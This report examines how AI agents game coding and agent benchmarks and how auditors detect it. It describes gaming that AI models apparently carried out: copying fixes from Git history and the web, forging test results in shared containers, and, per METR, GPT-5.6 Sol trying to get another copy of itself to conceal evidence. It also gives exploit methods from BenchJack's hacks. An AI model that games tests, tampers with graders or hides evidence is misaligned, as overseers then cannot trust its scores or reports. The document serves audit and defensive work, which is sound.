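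The agent then scans the code for the eight classes of flaw. It uses conventional analysis tools to search for known patterns, such as commands that run text as code. These tools miss most logic errors, so the agent also reads the code. For each suspected flaw, it records the location, severity and affected tasks.

In the third stage, the agent writes a hack and runs it. If the hack fails on some tasks, the agent can look at how the grader handles them, revise the hack and try again. Running the hack produces a score that anyone can check, which is useful because a report of a flaw can be a false alarm and is slow to check. If a program that attempts none of the tasks scores 100%, the benchmark has a flaw.

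The proof is only convincing if a model could do the same in a real evaluation, so BenchJack limits what the hack can do. The hack must start the benchmark through its official entry point without editing the benchmark beforehand. It must use the benchmark's normal agent software, with a stand-in program sending prepared replies in place of the model's. It may rely only on information a model could see and actions a model could take, and not on a mistake by whoever runs the evaluation.

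Two of the published hacks seem to conflict with these rules. The instructions forbid the agent to download files in order to cheat, but the hack for MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, downloads the original competition data to recover the answers. In the WebArena hack, the stand-in program also received the requests meant for the LLM judge and returned favourable verdicts, which a real agent working in a browser could not do. The hack was credited with solving all 812 WebArena tasks, but the paper doesn't report how many depended on those verdicts.

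### What the hacks achieved

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and report near-perfect scores on nine of them. They then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The table gives the share of tasks that each attack passed, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendices.

| Benchmark | First attack | After one round of patches | Weakness behind the second hack |
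|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | A list of likely answers still passed |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Agents could call a task impossible without giving a reason |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks ran in the agent's container |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | The grader relied on test output from the agent's container |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | The agent's code ran inside the grader |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | The grader relied on test output from the agent's container |
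| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | The agent and the grader shared a container |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | The agent and the grader shared a container |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Public data contained the answers |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | The agent and the grader shared a container |

AgentBench was the exception in the first attack because the hack worked on only one of its task types, where it passed all 300 tasks. SkillsBench's nine failures came from a problem loading containers, so its real exposure may be higher than 90%. The number of Terminal-Bench tasks is unclear because the paper's main table lists 89, but an appendix reports 241 hacked.

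BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is. One shared container can open every task to attack, while dozens of errors in individual tasks barely change its overall exposure. The flaw count is also less certain than the hack rates, because a working hack proves only the flaws it uses. The others are findings from the scan, which BenchJack records as not yet verified.

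The patches stopped almost all of the original hacks. If the team had rerun only those hacks, it would have concluded that the patches had fixed nearly everything. The second attack was a search for new hacks, and the patches cut the hack rate by more than half on only four benchmarks (WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro).

The team put these four benchmarks through further rounds of attack and repair. After three rounds, the share of hackable tasks was below 10% in all four, and BenchJack could no longer hack any task in WebArena or OSWorld. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall from "near 100%", although AgentBench began at 33%. The team chose these four because they had responded well to the first patches, so their results are a poor guide to what three rounds would do for the other six.

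### Why some designs cannot be patched

Patches were most likely to hold when the grader's evidence came from somewhere the agent could not control. If the agent has full administrator rights in a container it shares with the grader, it can replace almost any program the grader uses, including checks that a patch adds inside the container.

In Terminal-Bench, the patch placed a secret random marker before and after the test output so that an agent could not pass off its own text as the result. The agent could still replace the program that ran the tests, so the forged results appeared between genuine markers. In SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and BenchJack evaded this check by making its files bigger. The SWE-bench Verified patch rejected repairs that changed certain settings files, so BenchJack hid its code in an ordinary part of the project that the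 tests load.

Separating the grading from the agent partly protected SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Its patched version cut off the network, made the folder with the grading files read-only and interpreted the test output outside the container. BenchJack could not hack any of the 465 tasks from projects written in languages other than Python. But the tests still ran alongside the agent's code, and BenchJack made them print false results on 171 of the 266 Python tasks. For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues propose running the tests in a newly built container that receives only the agent's finished work, in a form that can't be altered.

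MLE-bench could still be exploited after a patch removed the hidden answers from the agent's container. The benchmark takes its competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website, and sets aside part of the public training data as a hidden test. Many test items still carried their identification numbers from the public data, so BenchJack looked up the numbers there and copied the answers. To prevent this, the developers would have to change the test data.

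Patches that lower the hack rate can also lower honest agents' scores. Wang and colleagues do not report how correct solutions scored after the patches, and some patches would clearly reject them. In one MLE-bench competition, the threshold for a gold medal was a perfect score. The patch required agents to beat the threshold instead of matching it, so BenchJack's perfect submission got only silver. Wang and colleagues count this as a success for the patch, but an honest agent with a perfect submission would also get only silver. The OSWorld patch gives every agent zero on tasks where the expected answer comes from the machine that the agent controls. Auditors need to run known correct solutions after each patch, just as they need to test a judge's defences on honest answers.

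After the first patch, OSWorld still had a weakness in its impossible tasks, where the right response is to say that the task can't be done. Originally, an agent could pass these tasks by declaring failure at once. The patch required at least three other actions first, so BenchJack waited three times before declaring failure and passed 29 tasks. The patch would also fail an honest agent that immediately recognised an impossible task and said so, but an agent that gave up on every task could still pass the impossible ones by waiting. Asking the agent to explain why the task is impossible would address the weakness more directly, though someone would then have to grade the explanation.

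### Possible hacks and observed hacks

A hack is possible if an auditor has shown that it would work, and observed if a model has used it during an evaluation. BenchJack finds possible hacks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown leading models using them in normal runs. Models have gamed real evaluations in other ways. Still, a benchmark on which every task is hackable can give an accurate score to a model that solves the tasks as intended.

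BenchJack also has advantages that a model taking the test usually lacks. It reads the scoring code before it begins, is told to look for a hack and can try repeatedly. A model under test normally sees only its task and environment, and according to the paper, some of the hacks might be hard for a model to produce. That is less reassuring for public benchmarks, because a model may have seen the scoring code in training or be able to look it up online.

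A benchmark's possible error can be much larger than its actual error. Zhu and colleagues estimated that flaws in WebArena inflated agents' scores by between 1.4% and 5.2%, while BenchJack's hacks passed every task. For SWE-bench Verified, they cite an earlier finding that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect repairs. These small figures are closer to the error in scores already published. The hack rates show how wrong a score could become if a model found the hack, which is most likely when developers train models on the benchmark's own score.

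Once a hack is shown to work, auditors can also search old results for it. For SWE-bench Verified, they could search stored repairs for added settings files that change how the tests report results. Finding none would rule out that hack but not others.

Failure to find a hack is weaker evidence than finding one, because another attacker might succeed. A Berkeley team's audit scored 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). BenchJack later scored 100%, so 73% was not the limit, although the audits may have differed in their rules or in the version they tested.

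The zero rates for WebArena and OSWorld after three rounds have the same weakness. Claude Code both attacked the benchmarks and wrote the patches, and it probably overlooked some of the same things in both roles. A different model, a person, or a later version of Claude Code might still find a hack. Finding no hacks therefore means little unless the auditor also reports which attacker they used and how long it tried.

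### Training an attacker against a reward model

Reward models can face a similar contest between attacker and defender, but the attacker can act only through text. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker, a language model, learned to write responses that the reward model scored highly. The Auditor, a small classifier, learned to recognise responses that exploited the reward model to score highly. The Hacker lost reward when the Auditor flagged its responses, so each had to adapt to the other.

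The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its final score, instead of reading the text. These activations can contain information that the score leaves out. To find examples of exploits without labelling them by hand, Beigi and colleagues compared each of the Hacker's responses with two existing answers to the same prompt, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected. They counted a response as a likely exploit if it scored higher than the preferred answer but its activations didn't differ from the rejected answer's in the way the preferred answer's did. This method could mislabel a response as an exploit if it was better than the preferred answer in some unfamiliar way.

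The team tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all selected for reward model scores above 0.85. Because of that selection, the reward model's average scores were close, at 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average confidence that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated the two groups less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

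The Auditor's confidence can then change the reward during training:

adjusted reward = reward × confidence^γ,

where γ controls how severe the penalty is. With γ = 2, a genuine response with the average values above would keep a reward of about 0.72, while an exploit would get about 0.04.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write code and could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. It gamed 3.8% of tasks before training with the reward model and 56.9% after ordinary training. When the Auditor adjusted the reward during training, the figure was 18.4%. The model also scored slightly higher on hidden tests with the Auditor (38.4%) than without it (37.1%). Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits, which is closer to patching a benchmark, reduced gaming only to 32.3%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that a model can eventually get around a single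 repair, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training.

Attacks spread between tasks more readily than detection did. A Hacker trained only to game code also became more sycophantic. When a user disputed a correct answer, it gave way 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. Auditors trained on sycophancy could detect overlong answers fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from code gaming was weak, with scores between 0.55 and 0.62 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. An Auditor that works well on one kind of exploit may therefore be nearly useless on another.

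The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which most outside auditors lack. Its results are also harder to verify than BenchJack's. A perfect score for a program that did no work is clear evidence of a flaw, but deciding whether a response is an exploit takes judgment. In the coding experiment, GPT-4 made that judgment and could have been wrong, which would make the gaming rates inaccurate. Even if its judgments were correct, the 18.4% rate is nearly five times the rate before training.

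## When does repeated gaming call for an audit?

One gamed run is reason enough to search the other runs, and gaming in many of them is reason for a full audit. A single case proves that a model can find a way to earn a pass it doesn't deserve during a real evaluation, which BenchJack's hacks could not prove. But on a benchmark of 500 tasks, one gamed pass adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the score. Repeated gaming shows that the method is easy to find, and the score then depends partly on how readily each model uses it. How much gaming is too much depends on what people use the score for. If two models are three points apart, gaming on 3% of the tasks could account for the whole difference.

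Auditors first read the transcripts of passing runs, which are full records of what the agent did. They then sort the gamed runs by cause, estimate how common gaming is, block the method used to game the evaluation, and score the models again.

### From a suspicious score to a cause

Many known cases involve Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to a project. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take their tasks from real projects whose developers have already made the change the agent is asked to make. If the container holds the project's complete Git history, it also holds that change, and an agent can copy it with a few commands.

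IQuestLab first reported an inflated score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1. According to AICybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated containers that let the model see later changes, and the score fell to 76.2% when the lab repeated the test in the official environment. A commenter on Hacker News credited an online discussion with finding the cause and noted that IQuestLab had published its transcripts. The transcripts gave outsiders more than the score to examine.

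Sometimes the first sign of gaming is the score itself. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found that a training run had gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend and reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Its other benchmark scores did not jump. Martin recounts in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the team suspected gaming and found three paths to the solution: the local Git history, the project's page on GitHub (a website that hosts code) and copies elsewhere on the web.

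Reviewers concentrate on passing runs because a failed attempt at gaming does not raise the score. Passes that used very little computing are a good place to start. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) points out that copying a repair takes far less text than exploring the code, editing it and testing it. But runs chosen because they look suspicious will contain more gaming than a random sample, so reading them can reveal what causes gaming but not how common it is.

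### Sorting the gamed runs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for gaming and sorted the cases into two types. Hamin and Edelman call these types solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring (*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*). In a test of contamination-prone security puzzles, for example, models searched the web for published walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, some disabled checks inside a test to make it pass. On CVE-Bench, some crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the security hole named in the task.

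Sorting cases by cause matters because each cause needs a different repair. Cutting off internet access stops a model from finding walkthroughs but does nothing about disabled checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses finer categories and lists the evidence for each. For example, a changed test configuration file suggests tampering with the harness, while a web search for the exact title of a bug report suggests looking up the fix.

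Such evidence still needs judgement. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the Git commands that can expose a future repair and notes that programmers use the same commands in ordinary work. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, judges the agent by what it obtained. Under its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an agent on Terminal-Bench may read a library's documentation. It also keeps its pass if it searched for the solution, found nothing and then worked out the answer. It loses the pass if it retrieved the solution, even if it then rewrote the code.

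The decision to audit does not depend on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI work argues that a score loses its meaning whenever a solution goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt never forbade it. Gaming also makes comparisons unfair to models that solve the task as intended.

### Estimating the rate from a sample

Suppose a model passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks, and reviewers read 100 of its passing runs, chosen at random, and find that 12 were gamed. If gamed passes count as failures, then

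corrected score = reported score × (1 − gamed share of passes),

which gives 80% × 0.88, or about 70%. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the gamed share runs from roughly 7% to 20%, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 64% to 74%. That is precise enough to show that 80% is wrong, but not to rank the model against another at 72%.

If the reviewers find no gaming in 100 passes, the true rate could still be 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 passes would contain no gaming about 5% of the time. In general, if reviewers find no gaming in n passes, the true rate could still be about 3 ÷ n.

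Finding rare gaming requires reading many runs. Hamin and Edelman estimated that at least 0.3% of runs succeeded through gaming on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, at least 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified (the sum of the rates for two types of gaming), and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. Someone who read 100 random runs would almost certainly see a case at a rate of 4.8%, but would have only a 26% chance of seeing one at 0.3%. They would have to read about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance at the lower rate.

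Models try to game tests much more often than they pass by gaming them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for gaming in its cybersecurity tests, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried it. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI believes that no gamed pass has got into its published results, because its staff read the transcripts first. How far a score is off depends on the share of passes that were gamed, not on how often the model tried.

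### Closing the path and scoring again

Counting every gamed pass as a failure can overcorrect, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. A second run with the shortcut blocked shows how many. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, did this in June 2026. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an automated auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. The auditor saw the problem and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model had found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the Git history. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

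Cursor then closed both paths by deleting each project's history before the agent started, restoring it only for scoring, and blocking the network except for listed sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus's score fell much less than its share of retrieved fixes would suggest. If the 63% of passes in which it retrieved the fix had counted as failures, its score would have been about 32%. Of the 731 tasks, it passed roughly 400 with a retrieved fix, but its total fell by only about 100 when it had to work alone, so it could apparently solve around three-quarters of those 400 itself. The rerun is therefore a better measure of what the model can do than the formula above, which gives a floor.

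The rerun can also overstate or understate gaming. Blocking the network removes legitimate help as well as answers, so some of the drop in score may have nothing to do with gaming. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions alone have little effect, though newer models may make more legitimate use of the web. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more gaming.

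Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages. The table shows each model at the highest setting Cursor listed for it.

| Model | Standard harness | Paths closed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
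| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer drops from third place to last, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to third. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. But the result is more believable because the study counts against Cursor's own model, which fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro.

Other teams close the same paths slightly differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up with no network access and no history from after the original bug report. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the history to a hidden folder and blocking GitHub's addresses, but warns that these fixes may be incomplete. The hidden folder is still inside the container, so an agent that searched the whole disk might find it.

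Auditors need to read transcripts from the rerun too, because some agents look for another way to game the test. When Superconductor, a company that sells tools for coding agents, cut off the Git history in its own benchmark, two agents tried to download more of it. The agent that had ranked first, Grok 4.5 running in Cursor, fell to eighth.

### When the result depends on how gaming is counted

Gaming can be so common that no way of counting the gamed attempts gives a usable score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected gaming more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code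 that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting gamed runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done some of the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

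The choice of rule changes the estimate more than twentyfold. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while at 270 hours it would be far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

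### Replacing a benchmark

Artificial Analysis decided in mid-June 2026 to drop SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* covers this decision and OpenAI's later withdrawal of its endorsement of the benchmark because of faulty tasks. DeepSWE, from a start-up called Datacurve, replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index. A month earlier, according to VentureBeat, Datacurve had published an audit that found Claude models passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by reading the answer in the Git history. Datacurve stood to gain from that finding, but it also published its data and transcripts for others to check, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

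After the switch, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Gaming can't explain the whole change. Removing gamed passes can't raise an agent's score, so Codex's 11-point gain must come from the different tasks. Replacing a benchmark removes that way to game the index, but unlike a rerun, it doesn't show how much gaming had inflated the old scores.

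New benchmarks can also be gamed. Artificial Analysis added checks for gaming to the index in August 2026. Under its current rules, it reports a gaming rate only when every passing run has been reviewed, and runs that fail the review score zero.

### How well detectors work

Most teams can't have people read every passing run, so they use software to find the suspicious ones. The least compute-intensive detectors search transcripts for particular commands. *FrogNano* (2026) first applies rules of this kind, then has an LLM judge examine the runs they flag. The judge is told that most flagged runs are false positives and that its job is to throw these out.

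CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends a similar sequence. CAISI staff started with oversensitive LLM reviewers, checked the flags by hand and tightened the criteria over time. The reviewers became more reliable when staff gave them the intended solution and examples of what not to flag. Using several models as reviewers also helped because their disagreements exposed unclear rules.

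Two papers from 2026 give very different impressions of how good such detectors are. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts that covers 54 kinds of gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, with instructions to make the gaming subtle, and three software engineers checked them. About half (249) contain no gaming. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several together.

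The paper once describes the 63% as the share of gamed runs detected, but it defines the measure as macro F1, which is normally the average of the F1 scores for the gamed and the honest runs. Random guessing on an evenly split set would score about 50%, so 45% is a very poor result. Seeing other runs, especially honest ones, helped the models recognise what was unusual. They had most trouble with gaming they could recognise only from the meaning of the code, while people handled both this and the more superficial kind well.

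*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports much better figures on another collection, Terminal-Wrench. Its detector converts each transcript into a list of numbers and applies a simple classifier called a linear probe. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest runs, the probe caught 83.0% of the gamed runs, compared with 71.3% for an LLM judge with the same information. The probe also cost about one ten-thousandth as much per run. Across all thresholds, the two were almost equally good (0.947 for the probe and 0.951 for the judge, where guessing scores 0.5).

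The test material probably explains much of the difference between the papers' results. TRACE was designed to make gaming hard to spot, whereas the probe was tested on runs from the same collection it was trained on. The probe's catch rate may be lower for kinds of gaming that the collection doesn't include.

Even a detector that catches 83% of gamed runs is better for choosing which transcripts people should read than for measuring the rate of gaming. Suppose 30 of 1,000 passing runs are gamed. The probe would flag about 25 of them, along with 48 or 49 honest runs. Reviewers would have about 73 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but only a third of the flags would be correct. Anyone who counted every flag as a gamed run would put the gaming rate at 7% when it is 3%.

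Planting loopholes avoids the problem of deciding what counts as gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds tasks with known loopholes, so software can record with certainty whether a model used one. The rate applies only to the planted loopholes, and a model that doesn't use them may still find others.

Asking the model whether it gamed a test is less dependable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to gaming, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

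### When detected gaming falls

Detected gaming can fall because models game less or because detectors catch less of it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a training experiment with uncleaned containers in which the team tracked attempts to look up future repairs by counting keywords, such as the Git command that lists a project's whole history. A model that switched to a different command, for example, would lower the count without gaming any less.

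Training can encourage a model to switch from open to hidden gaming if it penalises only the gaming that a detector catches. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. There was already some evidence for this concern in the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, which included cases where GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

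Cursor's comparison of two harnesses can help show whether a fall in flags means less gaming. If the gap between the standard and restricted scores also shrinks, models are probably making less use of the paths that the restricted harness closes. If the gap stays the same, the gaming has probably become harder to see. Neither the flags nor the gap would reveal a path that is open in both harnesses.

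Auditors can also sample the unflagged passes at random, as they would for a safety judge. If they find 3 gamed runs in a sample of 200, they can estimate that about 1.5% of unflagged passes are gamed, though the true rate could be as high as 4%. Repeating this each time the flag count drops would show whether that rate is rising, if reviewers can still recognise the gaming.

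## What can a stalled or saturated score reveal about the evaluator?

A score that stops rising is a reason to check the grader, even when nobody has caught a model gaming the test. The models, the tasks or the grader may be the cause, and the score alone doesn't show which. To find out, an auditor has to look at which tasks the models fail and whether they deserved to fail them.

### Saturation and stagnation

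*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's real ceiling, as is probably the case when the five best models all score about 97%. If the top scores are that close but well below the ceiling, for example all about 40%, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise the scores again.

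*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler rule that counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of the benchmarks it covers had saturated and 25 had not. But a large test still clearly separates a model that scores 82% from one that scores 91%, so a fixed threshold can lead people to retire a benchmark too early.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks. For each, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and compared it with the gap's standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

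saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²).

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant on its own. Private test questions gave no visible protection, but only four benchmarks had them.

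The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index works. Nobody knows the real ceiling of most benchmarks, so the index uses the best score so far, which means a benchmark stuck at 40% can count as highly saturated. The formula also treats each test as if it had only the square root of its number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With this adjustment, any gap below about seven points counts as high saturation on a 500-task benchmark with scores near 80%. With the ordinary standard error, the limit would be about 1.5 points. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary version, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. Larger tests appeared less saturated partly because the formula includes test size.

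### When a gap is too small to matter

For a benchmark with n tasks and a pass rate p, the ordinary standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

Suppose two models score 80.9% and 80.0% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.5 points (the square root of 1.8² + 1.8²). The gap is only 0.9 points, and it would have to be about 4.9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

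Comparing the models task by task is more precise because both attempted the same tasks, and only tasks where their results differ affect the gap between their scores. If they differ on 40 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about √40 ÷ 500, or 1.3 points, so a gap of 0.9 points could still easily be chance.

### Three explanations of a plateau

A score may stall because the models have reached their limit. In that case, the failed outputs really are wrong, and a reviewer who reads them will agree with the grader. Akhtar and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen again after such plateaus when developers introduced models that reason at length or use tools.

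Alternatively, the benchmark may have few tasks left that separate the models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that improving models solve the easy tasks first, so the share of tasks that still separate them keeps shrinking. *SimGuide* (2026) gives a small example from a benchmark that compares ways of describing a user's preferences to an AI agent. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, all five planned comparisons gave a clear result. Only three did with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because many tasks had perfect scores, which put them at the ceiling. The paper recommends reporting how many tasks are at the ceiling alongside the average score.

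Models that score alike on a saturated benchmark can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past models and benchmarks, using tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. An LLM judge received only correct solutions and compared those from newer models with those from older models of known ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder tasks. Across 16 models, the prediction error was 5.3 times lower than when they assumed that each new model was as good as the average older one.

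The method was less reliable when new kinds of models appeared. Judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and in mathematics and science the method failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. The method can show that models differ even when their scores are saturated, but the judge also needs to be audited.

The grader may also be rejecting correct work. In that case, scores level off below 100%, successive models fail the same tasks, and a reviewer who reads the failed outputs finds that some are correct.

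### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

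The audit, published in February, covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, described a new feature without naming any function. Its tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

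Three engineers had already checked each of these tasks in 2024. They had to predict which correct repairs the tests might reject, whereas the 2026 reviewers knew which tasks a strong model kept failing. A plateau makes a review easier by narrowing it to a short list of tasks that may be faulty.

### The implied ceiling

Of the 138 audited tasks, 82 were flawed, which is 16.4% of the 500-task benchmark. If no honest repair could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have fewer than 14 tasks left to gain, so a benchmark that seems to have stagnated with a fifth of its tasks unsolved would actually be close to saturation.

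The real ceiling could be lower, because the audit left out 362 tasks whose tests might also reject correct repairs. It could also be higher, because some flawed tasks may still be solvable. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can pass a narrow test if it happens to choose the expected name.

Later scores suggest that models can pass many of the 82 flawed tasks. *SWE-bench*, an online reference page, lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 80.8% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 93.9% is about 470 tasks, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones, even if it passed all the others. Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 by 24 points on SWE-Bench Pro and almost 10 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so better coding probably explains part of the jump. But a model could also pass a flawed task by remembering the answer.

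### Memorised answers

OpenAI first suspected memorisation when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Such tasks help detect memorisation because they don't give solvers all the information needed to pass the tests, so a model that passes must have guessed well or found the missing information elsewhere. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this parameter and correctly dated its introduction to around version 4.1.

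Those 31 passes account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top score gained over the previous six months. The model may not have memorized all 31 answers, because some missing details are easy to guess, especially for a model that has learned a project's conventions.

OpenAI therefore tested for memorisation directly. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the tests, then questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns each to see what they could recall. One LLM judge rated how much new detail each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then read the strongest examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the repair, including line numbers.

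The published examples prove that the models saw some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI does not say how many, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. The narrow tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so a score of 80.9% could be close to a model's true ability by accident. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

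### What an audit of failures leaves out

Because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, its audit could find false rejections but was poorly suited to finding false acceptances. Models pass tasks whose tests are too lenient, so those tasks don't appear among the frequent failures. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence of false acceptances on SWE-bench Verified. To find them, an auditor also has to review a sample of passes.

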